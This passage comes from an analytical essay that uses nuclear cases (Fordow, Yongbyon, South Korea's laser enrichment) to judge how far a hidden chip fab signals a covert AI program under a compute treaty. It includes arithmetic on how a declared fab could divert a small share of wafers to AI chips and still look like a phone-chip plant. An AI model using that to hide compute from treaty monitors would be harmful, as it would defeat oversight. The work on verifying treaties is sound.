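The last row of the table, research-reactor fuel, is harder to rule out by size. Iran also runs a small research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to 20%. In 2010 it agreed with Brazil and Turkey on a swap that would have brought it 120 kilograms of this fuel, enough to last for years. Fordow could have made that much in a few years. But Iran did not offer this explanation in 2009, when it said the plant would enrich only to 5%. It announced the switch to 20% in 2011. A civilian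 purpose that fits the plant counts for less when the owner first offers it two years after the plant comes to light, and after governments have pointed out that the original purpose does not fit.

Later evidence has mostly supported the suspicion. In 2018 Israel took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright's institute studied some of them and concluded that Iran had originally planned Fordow to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year, as part of a weapons program it stopped in 2003. Iran says the archive is fake. In 2023 inspectors found uranium particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons-grade and far above what power reactors use. Iran was already enriching uranium to 60% there.

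### How often secret plants have belonged to weapons programs

Two plants in one country are a small sample. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built a larger one by searching for every enrichment or reprocessing plant that any country began work on between 1939 and 2012. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other material used in bombs, from spent reactor fuel.) They searched the public record on 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) provides a version of the data that lists 253.

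Fuhrmann and Tkach coded a plant as covert if work on it began without the international community's knowledge. They coded it as military if a source said it was part of a weapons program, if it made or was meant to make material for bombs, or if the armed forces helped to build or run it. By these rules, about 60% of the plants had a military use and 40% were purely civilian.

Fuhrmann and Tkach count 21 of the 31 countries as having built at least one plant in secret. They judge that all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons program, though they add that historians still debate how much some of these countries wanted a bomb. Plants that were civilian throughout, such as those in the Netherlands, tended to be public from the start.

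A likelihood ratio shows how strong this evidence is. Fuhrmann and Tkach count 22 countries that built plants at least partly for military purposes, which leaves nine that did not. Suppose the 21 countries with secret plants all fall among the 22. Then 95% of the military group built in secret and none of the civilian group did, so the ratio of the two shares is infinite. That result depends on having no secret plants among only nine civilian cases. If one of the 21 actually belonged in the civilian group, the shares would be 20 out of 21 and one out of ten, and the ratio would fall to about 9.5. With three such cases it would be about 3.8. An analyst could reasonably use a ratio between 4 and 10, which is strong evidence but well short of proof.

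The coding may also inflate the result. Researchers who learn that a plant was secret, or that soldiers guarded the building site, are more likely to describe it as part of a weapons program, and Fuhrmann and Tkach then record it as military. To that extent, secrecy influences the recorded purpose that it is supposed to predict. Secret civilian work may also be missing from the data, because intelligence agencies spend less effort looking for it.

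Many of the secret plants are also poor comparisons for a modern case. The dataset includes the American plants at Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but in 1943 the United States had no treaty obligation to tell anyone about them. An analyst today needs cases of states that promised not to build weapons and then hid a plant, and there are far fewer of those. A count by country also leaves out timing, since a state may have had a weapons program in one decade and an unrelated secret laboratory in another.

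Counting plants instead of countries would lessen some of these problems, but the circularity would remain. The dataset supports the view that secret plants usually go with weapons programs, but not the assumption that they always do.

The United States seems to have drawn a similar line between open and secret plants in its diplomacy. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a statistical study of American behavior towards states with these technologies, found that Washington made more cooperative overtures to states with openly known laboratory-scale plants, but fewer to states that made a concerted effort to keep their plants secret.

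### South Korea's laser experiment

South Korea illustrates the timing problem. It had a weapons program in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure, but its undeclared laser enrichment took place in early 2000. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute turned uranium metal into vapor and tuned the lasers to pick out uranium-235. They ran the experiment at least three times, and the product averaged about 10% uranium-235, though some of it reached 77%.

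That last figure would alarm anyone who saw it alone, since it is far above what reactors need and not far below weapons-grade. But the scientists made only 0.2 grams of product, containing roughly 0.02 grams of uranium-235. The IAEA's usual yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is more than a million times as much.

A laboratory enrichment experiment is too small to supply reactor fuel or bombs. Scientists may run one out of curiosity, or as research that a state might one day want to scale up. South Korea's government said the scientists who ran such experiments there had acted without its knowledge. It reported the work itself shortly after accepting a stricter inspection agreement, and inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued.

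The episode still mattered, because a state that can enrich uranium with lasers knows something useful for a weapons program, and South Korea had also separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s without reporting it. But most people did not conclude that it was building a bomb, and with hindsight they seem to have been right. The case shows that a failure to declare enrichment is weak evidence of a weapons program unless it is accompanied by something else, such as a suitable scale or a run of suspicious purchases.

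### An option is not a decision

In November 2007, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003. They defined the program as work on designing and building a weapon, plus any secret uranium conversion and enrichment. This definition excluded the enrichment at Natanz, which Iran had declared by then and was still expanding.

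The agencies also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons. Newspapers gave this half of the assessment much less attention. The two halves were consistent, because a country can stop designing warheads and still keep learning to make the material for them. If it later decides to build a weapon, it will already have done the slowest part of the work.

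Fordow exposed a weakness in the estimate, which judged that Iran had probably not resumed secret enrichment work by the middle of 2007. Construction at Fordow had started in 2006. This shows that the halt was narrower than many readers supposed, but not that Iran had gone back to designing weapons.

American agencies were still making the same distinction in 2025. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorized restarting the program he had suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. In June, after President Trump had publicly dismissed her assessment, Gabbard said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. Both statements could be true, because Iran could be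 able to build a weapon quickly without having decided to build one.

Political scientists call the intermediate position hedging. A hedging state builds up its technical ability under the legal cover of a civilian program and puts off the decision to make a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, follow the scholar Vipin Narang in distinguishing hedging from hiding, in which a state pursues a weapon in secret, and from sprinting, in which it races for one openly. States can move between these strategies as the risk of detection changes. Allison and Herzog also explain that the final decision is hard to observe because engineers can assemble a weapon in small laboratories, while an enrichment plant needs large and visible infrastructure.

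An enrichment plant is the part of a weapons effort that outsiders are most likely to see, and both hedging and hiding involve one. As a made-up example, suppose that before finding a plant like Fordow, an analyst gives a 60% chance that a state wants only fuel, 30% that it wants to keep the option of a bomb, and 10% that it has decided to build one. Suppose also that the chance of its secretly building such a plant is 2% in the first case, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. After the discovery, the probability that the state wants only fuel drops to 8%, the probability that it is keeping the option rises to 59%, and the probability that it has decided on a bomb rises to 33%.

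The analyst should be fairly confident that the fuel story is false, but still think it more likely than not that no one has decided to build a weapon. Different starting numbers would give different answers, but the pattern will hold whenever hedgers and bomb-builders are about equally likely to build secret plants. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs evidence of work on the weapon itself, such as tests of the explosives that compress a uranium core.

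Fuhrmann and Tkach mention Japan as a country that may have developed enrichment and reprocessing partly to keep the option of building weapons. They do not class such cases as military, because there was no active weapons program. The civilian group in their dataset may therefore include states with some interest in weapons.

The distinction between a state that could build a bomb in a few weeks and one that has started building matters for choosing a response. A state that has not decided to build a bomb can still be persuaded not to, and an attack might lead it to decide to build one. The objection that such a state is nearly as dangerous as one that has started has some merit, and Israel acted on that sort of reasoning in June 2025.

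### Iran and North Korea by December 2026

The latest Iranian case reverses the usual problem, because Iran has declared a plant that nobody outside the country can find. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA issued a comprehensive report on Iran's failures to meet its safeguards obligations, part of an investigation into undeclared material and sites that goes back more than two decades (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach, and the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in.

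The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). At a UN Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, again asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By mid-November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel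 complex targeted in 2025.

Applying the size test to a plant requires knowing how many centrifuges it has. In this case, even that number might not help much because of the uranium Iran already has. In June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. The Jerusalem Post reports that, by the IAEA's definition, about 42 kilograms is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten. Iran Watch estimates that a site with 1,566 centrifuges could turn 60% material into fuel for five weapons in about a month, but would need two years and nine months if it started from natural uranium. A site with about 1,000 centrifuges would cover the area of two and a half basketball courts.

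A state with such a stock might not need another plant. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) calculates that 40 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% would work directly in an implosion weapon. It also says that the 2025 war severely degraded Iran's ability to make the weapon, so estimates of how long that would take are very uncertain. The uranium and Iran's refusal of inspections are now much better evidence of a weapons option than the Isfahan plant is. They still don't show that anyone has decided to build a weapon, and Iran has one more reason than in 2009 not to tell outsiders where its plants are.

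North Korea is at the other extreme. It left the NPT in 2003, expelled the last inspectors in 2009 and has tested six nuclear devices, so analysts argue about whether a building is an enrichment plant and seldom about what the plant is for. In *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, for example, Lewis and Lair (2025) used satellite images to match a building site at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, with an older plant at Kangson. Both had a long central hall surrounded by offices and support rooms, and the new hall was about 95 meters long and 24 wide.

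Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the IAEA said the new building could hold up to 28 cascades and North Korea had started running an expanded annex at Kangson. Builders began extending the original Yongbyon plant in the middle of that month and had finished the outside by late October, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) describes the extension as part of a continuing expansion of weapons-grade production.

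That original plant once had a better civilian explanation than Fordow's. In November 2010 North Korea showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts said that it had 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and that it would fuel a small power reactor under construction nearby, which was to produce 25 to 30 megawatts. Scaled down, Holdren's figure implies that the reactor would need about 4,000 SWU a year, well within the plant's stated capacity, so the plant would have passed the size test. But it was also large enough to supply at least one bomb a year, and North Korea had already tested two.

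## Testing the civilian explanation of a fab

The original Yongbyon plant passed the size test and still served a weapons program. It is a hard case among enrichment plants, but almost any fab would pass the same test, because chips have civilian buyers at every scale of production. An analyst can still ask who would buy a discovered fab's output, whether the fab's size suits those buyers, and what else it could make, but the answers are much less likely to expose a false civilian explanation than they would be for an enrichment plant.

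### How many fabs there are, and what they make

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a database from the chip industry's trade association, lists 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 future sites with varying chances of starting volume production in 2026 or later. By comparison, Fuhrmann and Tkach count 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants. SEMI also counts 404 fabs and lines that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in modern logic and memory plants.

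More fabs are on the way. SEMI expects chipmakers to spend $159 billion on equipment in 2026, 29% more than in 2025. It expects spending to nearly double in the Americas and nearly triple in Europe and the Middle East. China has the most capacity and buys the most equipment. A government that wants a new fab in 2026 is not unusual.

Makers of medical devices, fighter jets, computers and industrial equipment use chips made with older processes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It adds that Chinese state-run funds have put more than $40 billion into such chips since 2014, so a government may well pay for a fab that makes them as industrial policy.

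The newest processes have a narrower market, and AI has recently taken over much of it. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of the 2026 output of N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes. Phones and personal computers dominated N3 until then and still account for most of the rest. The estimate for AI's share rises to 86% in 2027.

Epoch AI's figure of about 12% measures something different from the N3 estimate, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Epoch AI's figure covers 2025 and counts only AI chips from four designers, as a share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. The N3 estimate covers a single process family and also counts the central processors and networking chips used alongside AI chips in data centers. The share for the whole leading edge in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two.

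### AI chips are a civilian product too

Confirming that a fab makes AI chips, and not only phone chips, would be useful, but it would prove much less than finding highly enriched uranium, which has few uses besides weapons. AI chips run chatbots, coding assistants and search engines for paying customers, and demand for the chips exceeds what the industry can make.

Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, largely from a coding tool, and would have added more with more computing power. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC reported quarterly revenue of $40.2 billion, up 12% in three months, and credited strong demand for its leading-edge processes.

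In a shortage like this, a state has an obvious commercial reason to want its own supply. If AI chips take up more than half the wafers on a leading process, we would expect to find them on an unreported advanced line whether or not its owner was cheating. If a treaty made unmonitored production illegal, as the MIRI draft would, the fab would break that rule, but its chips might still be meant for an ordinary commercial use such as answering customer emails.

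### Working the size test

The calculation that discredited Fordow's civilian explanation requires a plant's capacity and the needs of both its supposed customer and a forbidden program. All three are available for a hypothetical fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. That is about 7% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates went into the world's chips in 2025, so the fab is substantial but not extraordinary. Suppose it makes phone chips on 95% of its wafers and AI chips on the other 5%.

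A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 dies as large as the H100's, and defects might leave 40 that work. The 5% share is 12,000 wafers a year, or about 480,000 working chips. That equals the same number of H100s if each chip matches an H100, or 160,000 if the fab uses an older process and each chip has a third of an H100's performance.

As a rough check, Chiam and colleagues calculate that 25% of the phone wafers on N3 in 2026, or about 109,000 wafers, could instead make about 700,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin processors. That is only about six per wafer, so 12,000 wafers would make roughly 77,000. But each Rubin contains two large dies and is several times as powerful as an H100, so the total computing power is similar.

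None of these chips would work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each had 80 gigabytes, like the H100, 480,000 chips would need about 38 million gigabytes. That is a little under 1% of world HBM demand in 2026, based on figures from Chiam and colleagues. A logic fab cannot make HBM, so a state without its own HBM plant would have to buy it, smuggle it or stockpile it. Stockpiling may be feasible. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the share of HBM that the largest AI chip designers did not account for rose to about 38% in late 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before American export controls.

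Researchers have published several guesses at how much computing power a covert AI program might have:

- A member of MIRI's staff guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's proposed agreement. The guess includes chips that owners hide before the agreement starts, and gaming processors that someone might buy up and adapt.
- The AI Futures Project gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents in one branch of its Plan A scenario. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 in that scenario.
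- The same group's median estimate for a Chinese effort to divert chips before a deal was about 1.5 million. This figure does not allow for the chance that someone detects the effort.

These figures are all stocks, mostly of chips that already exist when the agreement begins, while a fab produces a flow. The table shows how long the 5% share would take to match each figure if no chips wear out.

| Covert computing power (H100-equivalents) | Modern process, 480,000 a year | Older process, 160,000 a year |
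|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 days | 23 days |
| 500,000 | 12.5 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 million | 3.1 years | 9.4 years |

Under some treaties, much smaller amounts would matter. One wafer yields more than twice the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that usually hold 25, so one carrier would yield about 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days of training. The fab would fill a carrier with AI wafers roughly every 18 hours, and its size would still be consistent with a phone-chip fab.

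The assumed yield is high for a state new to advanced chipmaking. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that one Chinese company was expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, even with far more money and engineers behind it than most states could find. A secret fab might get 10 good chips from a wafer instead of 40, but it could make up the difference by giving AI chips 20% of its wafers. Most of the plant would still be making phone chips.

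A fab's size would reveal a covert program only if the program were enormous. In the Plan A scenario, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research in early 2029. To make that many H100-class chips in a year, a state would need 2.5 million wafers, most of the world's advanced output in 2025. It could not pass off a fab that large as a phone-chip plant. But a state that only wanted to exceed a treaty limit would need a tiny fraction of that output, and even less if the limit were stricter.

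Fordow failed the test because it was too small for its stated purpose of making fuel. A fab could look suspicious in the same way if it ran only the 1,000 wafers a month that the AI chips require, since a commercial firm would struggle to recover the cost of an advanced line on so little output. But the fab's small size wouldn't rule out other explanations, because companies and research institutes run small pilot lines to develop new processes, and a defense ministry might want a small line for radar and missile chips.

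An enrichment plant as large as Natanz was meant to be is a closer parallel to a fab. By Holdren's figures, 5% of the enrichment work needed to fuel a large reactor would produce enough uranium for one implosion bomb a year, so the operator of a large enough plant, like that of a fab, can hide forbidden work within civilian production. But Natanz had no obvious customer for its fuel, while a fab owner can nearly always name a customer for its chips.

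By the same arithmetic, a cheating state might not build a hidden fab at all. If 5% of a normal plant is enough, the state could declare the plant and hide only the 5%. Baker considers this possibility alongside secret fabs, and suggests that inspectors compare a declared fab with its design plans to find secret rooms, track its purchases of materials, and monitor everything that leaves the site. If those checks were weak, many cheats would use a declared fab instead of building a hidden one, so finding a hidden fab would be weaker evidence of cheating than if the checks were strong.

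### Switching products with a change of masks

The 5% share can change, and it may not exist yet when the analyst finds the fab. A chip's design is on its masks, so loading a different set changes the product. A modern chip takes several dozen masks, each about 15 centimetres square. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC makes chips for many customers on one line. Software tracks each carrier of wafers and selects the mask and settings for each machine, so one carrier can hold phone chips and the next AI chips.

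The comparison of phone wafers with Rubin processors assumes that the same fab can make either. Chiam and colleagues describe phones as a possible "release valve" for the shortage. If people buy fewer phones, TSMC can give the spare N3 wafers to AI chip designers without building anything. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die leaves the fab about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships, so a state that changed its masks might have usable chips a few months later.

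Switching a fab to AI chips takes more than a new set of masks. Engineers must design the AI chip for that fab's process, which can take years, and then print test wafers and correct mistakes. AI chips also have larger dies than phone chips, so each die is more likely to contain a defect, and a line with good yields on phone chips may have poor yields on AI chips at first. But the state can do most of this work before it switches, and engineers can do the design work in an office far from the fab.

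Centrifuges are flexible too, since operators can rearrange them to enrich uranium beyond reactor fuel to weapons grade. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that a state can do this faster as it accumulates enriched uranium. So ease of switching alone does not explain why a fab is harder to interpret.

An enrichment plant that switches from civilian to weapons production makes a material that power reactors don't use, and particles of it settle on equipment, where inspectors can collect them. The particles of uranium enriched to 83.7% found at Fordow were informative because a plant making ordinary reactor fuel would not produce them. By contrast, a fab that switches from phone chips to AI chips uses the same silicon, gases and machines as before. Inspectors can look for other signs of AI chip production, but even a complete set would only show that the fab makes a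 product that thousands of companies buy legally.

### Hard to tell apart, and used everywhere

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe developed a general theory of why some dual-use technologies are easier to control than others. They note that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label explains little. They think two features matter more. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

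Vaynman and Volpe score distinguishability by how similar the military and civilian versions are in appearance, development and deployment, and by how quickly one can become the other. Integration depends on the range of uses and on how cheaply people can adopt the technology. Inspectors need a closer look to catch a violation when distinguishability is low, and a close look is more likely to reveal unrelated military or commercial secrets when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but won't accept them.

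Long-range rockets show how the first feature can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its nuclear missiles. The United States wanted inspectors at both kinds of site before it would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American officials could now tell them apart from a distance. They stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

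Vaynman and Volpe then checked the theory against 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which gave them 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | 2 | Agreements on both: long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | 6 | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, a narrow agreement on early biological weapons, none on the other three |
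| Easy to distinguish, widely used | 16 | Agreements on all, usually with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | 5 | No agreement on four; a ban on biological weapons without verification |

They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Since they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, another team might get a different count. The last row contains only five episodes, including motor vehicles, which governments seem never to have tried seriously to limit. The pattern is suggestive, but the detailed histories are more persuasive than the totals.

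Civilian nuclear technology is hard to tell apart from military nuclear technology, but its main use is generating electricity, and its plants are separate from the rest of industry. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this made inspections tolerable, because inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear know-how for the Soviet Union, but raised no fears about military secrets outside the nuclear program.

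The dataset does not include fabs because it leaves out components and factories that are not weapons in themselves. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration. They warn that adding such cases would unfairly favor their theory, because governments have had little reason to limit these technologies. Placing fabs in the scheme therefore goes beyond their findings.

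Even so, fabs seem to belong fairly clearly in the dead zone by these criteria, along with drones and cyber weapons. A fab that makes chips for a banned training run looks much like one that makes chips for phones, and chips go into most of the economy and most modern weapons. However, the criteria were designed for weapons, and the forbidden use of a fab's chips might not be military.

The two features also help explain the difference in likelihood ratios, although Vaynman and Volpe were writing about treaties, not evidence. When distinguishability is low, a plant looks much the same to an analyst whether its owner is honest or cheating. This is true of both enrichment plants and fabs. But enrichment is a niche technology, so an honest owner must have one of a few known customers, and the analyst can check whether there is a reactor and who supplies it. Chips are used so widely that an analyst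 who rules out phones still has to consider cars, routers, medical scanners and radar.

Allied inspectors faced this problem in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, so the inspectors had to separate machines for general use from machines meant for war material. They found this hard even with access to the factories. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could serve both purposes, and Germany argued that it needed them to pay reparations. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's account of one firm, Rhein-Metall, which produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

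### A fab outside the known set

Comparing a discovered fab with all 1,612 entries on SEMI's list may be misleading, since only a much smaller group of them could make a competitive AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest patterns. The survey concludes that nobody can currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly says that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult".

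Fabs are also expensive and slow to build. TSMC (2026) spent $40.9 billion on capital projects in 2025, but Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two more years because it has to build new cleanrooms before it can install machines. A state building a fab in secret would have to do so without open access to ASML or most other suppliers. Baker proposes monitoring those suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases and using satellites to look for construction.

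A working leading-edge fab that was on nobody's list should count as stronger evidence than an unlisted fab for car chips, because its owner would have had to spend a great deal of money and obtain machines that only one company makes. The industry's records are good enough to make checking a fab against a list practical. SEMI's database gives the process, capacity and product type of each line, and anyone can buy the current edition for $5,600.

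A rare find is strong evidence of cheating only if cheating states are much more likely than honest ones to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cheating state in ten would build an unlisted leading-edge fab, against one honest state in fifty. The likelihood ratio would be 5, which is respectable evidence. Now suppose that export controls prevent the state from buying advanced chips, so that even an honest government badly wants to make its own, and one honest state in twenty would build such a fab. The ratio falls to 2. The difficulty of building a fab makes one unlikely under both hypotheses, so it strengthens the evidence only if it discourages honest states more than cheats.

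The argument is also weaker for older processes. China's SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that Huawei did not plan a chip to match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. But the older-process fab in the table, whose chips are each equivalent to a third of an H100, would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents in about three years. It would also look much more like an ordinary fab to an outsider.

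*How to Catch a GPU* expects this problem to grow. As AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, a treaty would have to forbid smaller training runs, and smaller and simpler fabs could supply the chips for them. It argues that those fabs would still be easier to find than the data centers that used their chips, so hidden data centers would become a problem first. It suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. MIRI's notes in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* give another reason to track the equipment: AI chips last only a few years, but a state that acquires the means to make them can keep producing more, even after it leaves the treaty.

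An analyst should ask which process a discovered fab can run before deciding how suspicious it is. A previously unknown leading-edge fab would deserve urgent attention, but that is the kind a state is least able to build in secret. An analyst is more likely to find a hidden fab that runs an older process, and it could have any of hundreds of ordinary customers.

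## Weighing the fact that the fab was hidden

A fab with ordinary customers can normally operate in the open, while a state with a covert AI program would have an obvious reason to hide one. Secrecy therefore counts against a fab's owner, but only to the extent that honest owners of similar fabs would have been open about theirs.

The likelihood ratio for a hidden fab is the product of two factors. The first is the rate at which cheating states build that kind of fab, divided by the rate at which honest states do. The second, the secrecy factor, is the share of cheating owners who hide their fabs, divided by the share of honest owners who do. Because at most 100% of cheating owners can hide their fabs, the secrecy factor is at most 2 if half of honest owners hide theirs, and at most 20 if one in twenty do.

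### Reasons to hide a fab that break no AI treaty

Export controls give some owners a strong reason to hide. Suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complained that many important chipmaking tools are off limits only to certain Chinese chipmakers, so suppliers can ship them to anyone else in China. A fab's apparent owner therefore determines what equipment it can buy, and a company on the Entity List gains by hiding its ownership even if the fab makes only phone chips.

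Losing suppliers can cripple an ordinary business. American controls had effectively cut off Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, from 5G technology until it launched a new phone in August 2023, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

Companies also hide things from competitors. ASML limits its knowledge of EUV lithography to selected employees, and in 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets. But the need to protect trade secrets better explains why a company would restrict access to a fab than why it would hide the fab's existence. TSMC guards its production methods closely and still tells investors where its fabs are.

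A government might also hide a fab because it fears sabotage. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and a fab's machines are at least as delicate. This motive is more speculative than the others because the well-known cases of sabotage come from the nuclear field.

Finally, a defense ministry may not want an enemy to know which fab makes the chips for its radar and missiles, and an AI treaty might not restrict those chips. But armed forces also want AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes procurement documents from institutions linked to the Chinese military that requested them. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents showed. The documents were public, so military customers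 don't always keep their purchases secret.

### Fabs said to serve Huawei under other names

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a Washington trade group, warned its members that Huawei was building secret fabs across China to get around American sanctions, according to a presentation seen by Bloomberg. The association said Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building three more, with about $30 billion in state funding, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023). TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei’s expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023) noted that neither Huawei nor the association responded to the story at the time.

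Most of the alleged output was unremarkable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists logic chips at 28 and 40 nanometres, standard memory, image sensors and radio chips, for uses including cars and wearable devices. According to Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls said it was "no surprise" that Huawei and other restricted firms had sought state support to develop their own technology.

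The evidence that has come out since varies in quality. In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against several firms, including a memory maker called SwaySure. They said that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure and that its ultimate owner, a Shenzhen state investment company, also controlled PXW, a chipmaker already on the Entity List. Some of their footnotes cite question-and-answer pages on the Chinese site Baidu, which are weak evidence. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the department's December 2024 rules did cover SwaySure.

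In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reports that people familiar with the matter told the newspaper Huawei was the key player behind all three. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* adds that SwaySure ran one and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, ran another. South Korean media put the whole network at seven firms with 11 fabs (DIGITIMES).

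The newest claim is that Huawei and SwaySure are building a large memory plant. Amir (2026) suggests in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* that Huawei wants its own supply of high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend AI chips because sanctions stop it from buying any directly from foreign makers. Huawei denies operating a network of fabs. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* puts the plant's planned capacity at 140,000 wafers a month but says nobody has independently confirmed the plans. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* traces many of the technical details to a single account on X.

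If the allegations are true, Huawei concealed its connection to the fabs but not the fabs themselves, which reporters could visit and satellites could photograph. A company that feared export controls would behave this way, because the controls depend on ownership. Hiding ownership would do little to thwart treaty inspectors looking for AI chips, who would want to see inside a fab regardless of who owned it. But over three years, the alleged products have come to include memory for AI chips as well as parts for cars and phones, so an analyst who reasonably dismissed the network in 2023 would have grounds to look again.

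### The Shenzhen lithography machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype EUV lithography machine (full story in Daily Sabah, *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Former ASML engineers had copied the company's design, using some components from second-hand machines. The prototype, finished in early 2025, could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

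The secrecy went well beyond commercial discretion. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. The government had classified the work under national security, and nobody outside the compound was allowed to know what the team was building or even that they were there. Huawei, which helped coordinate the effort, kept its own teams isolated from one another. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to Reuters.

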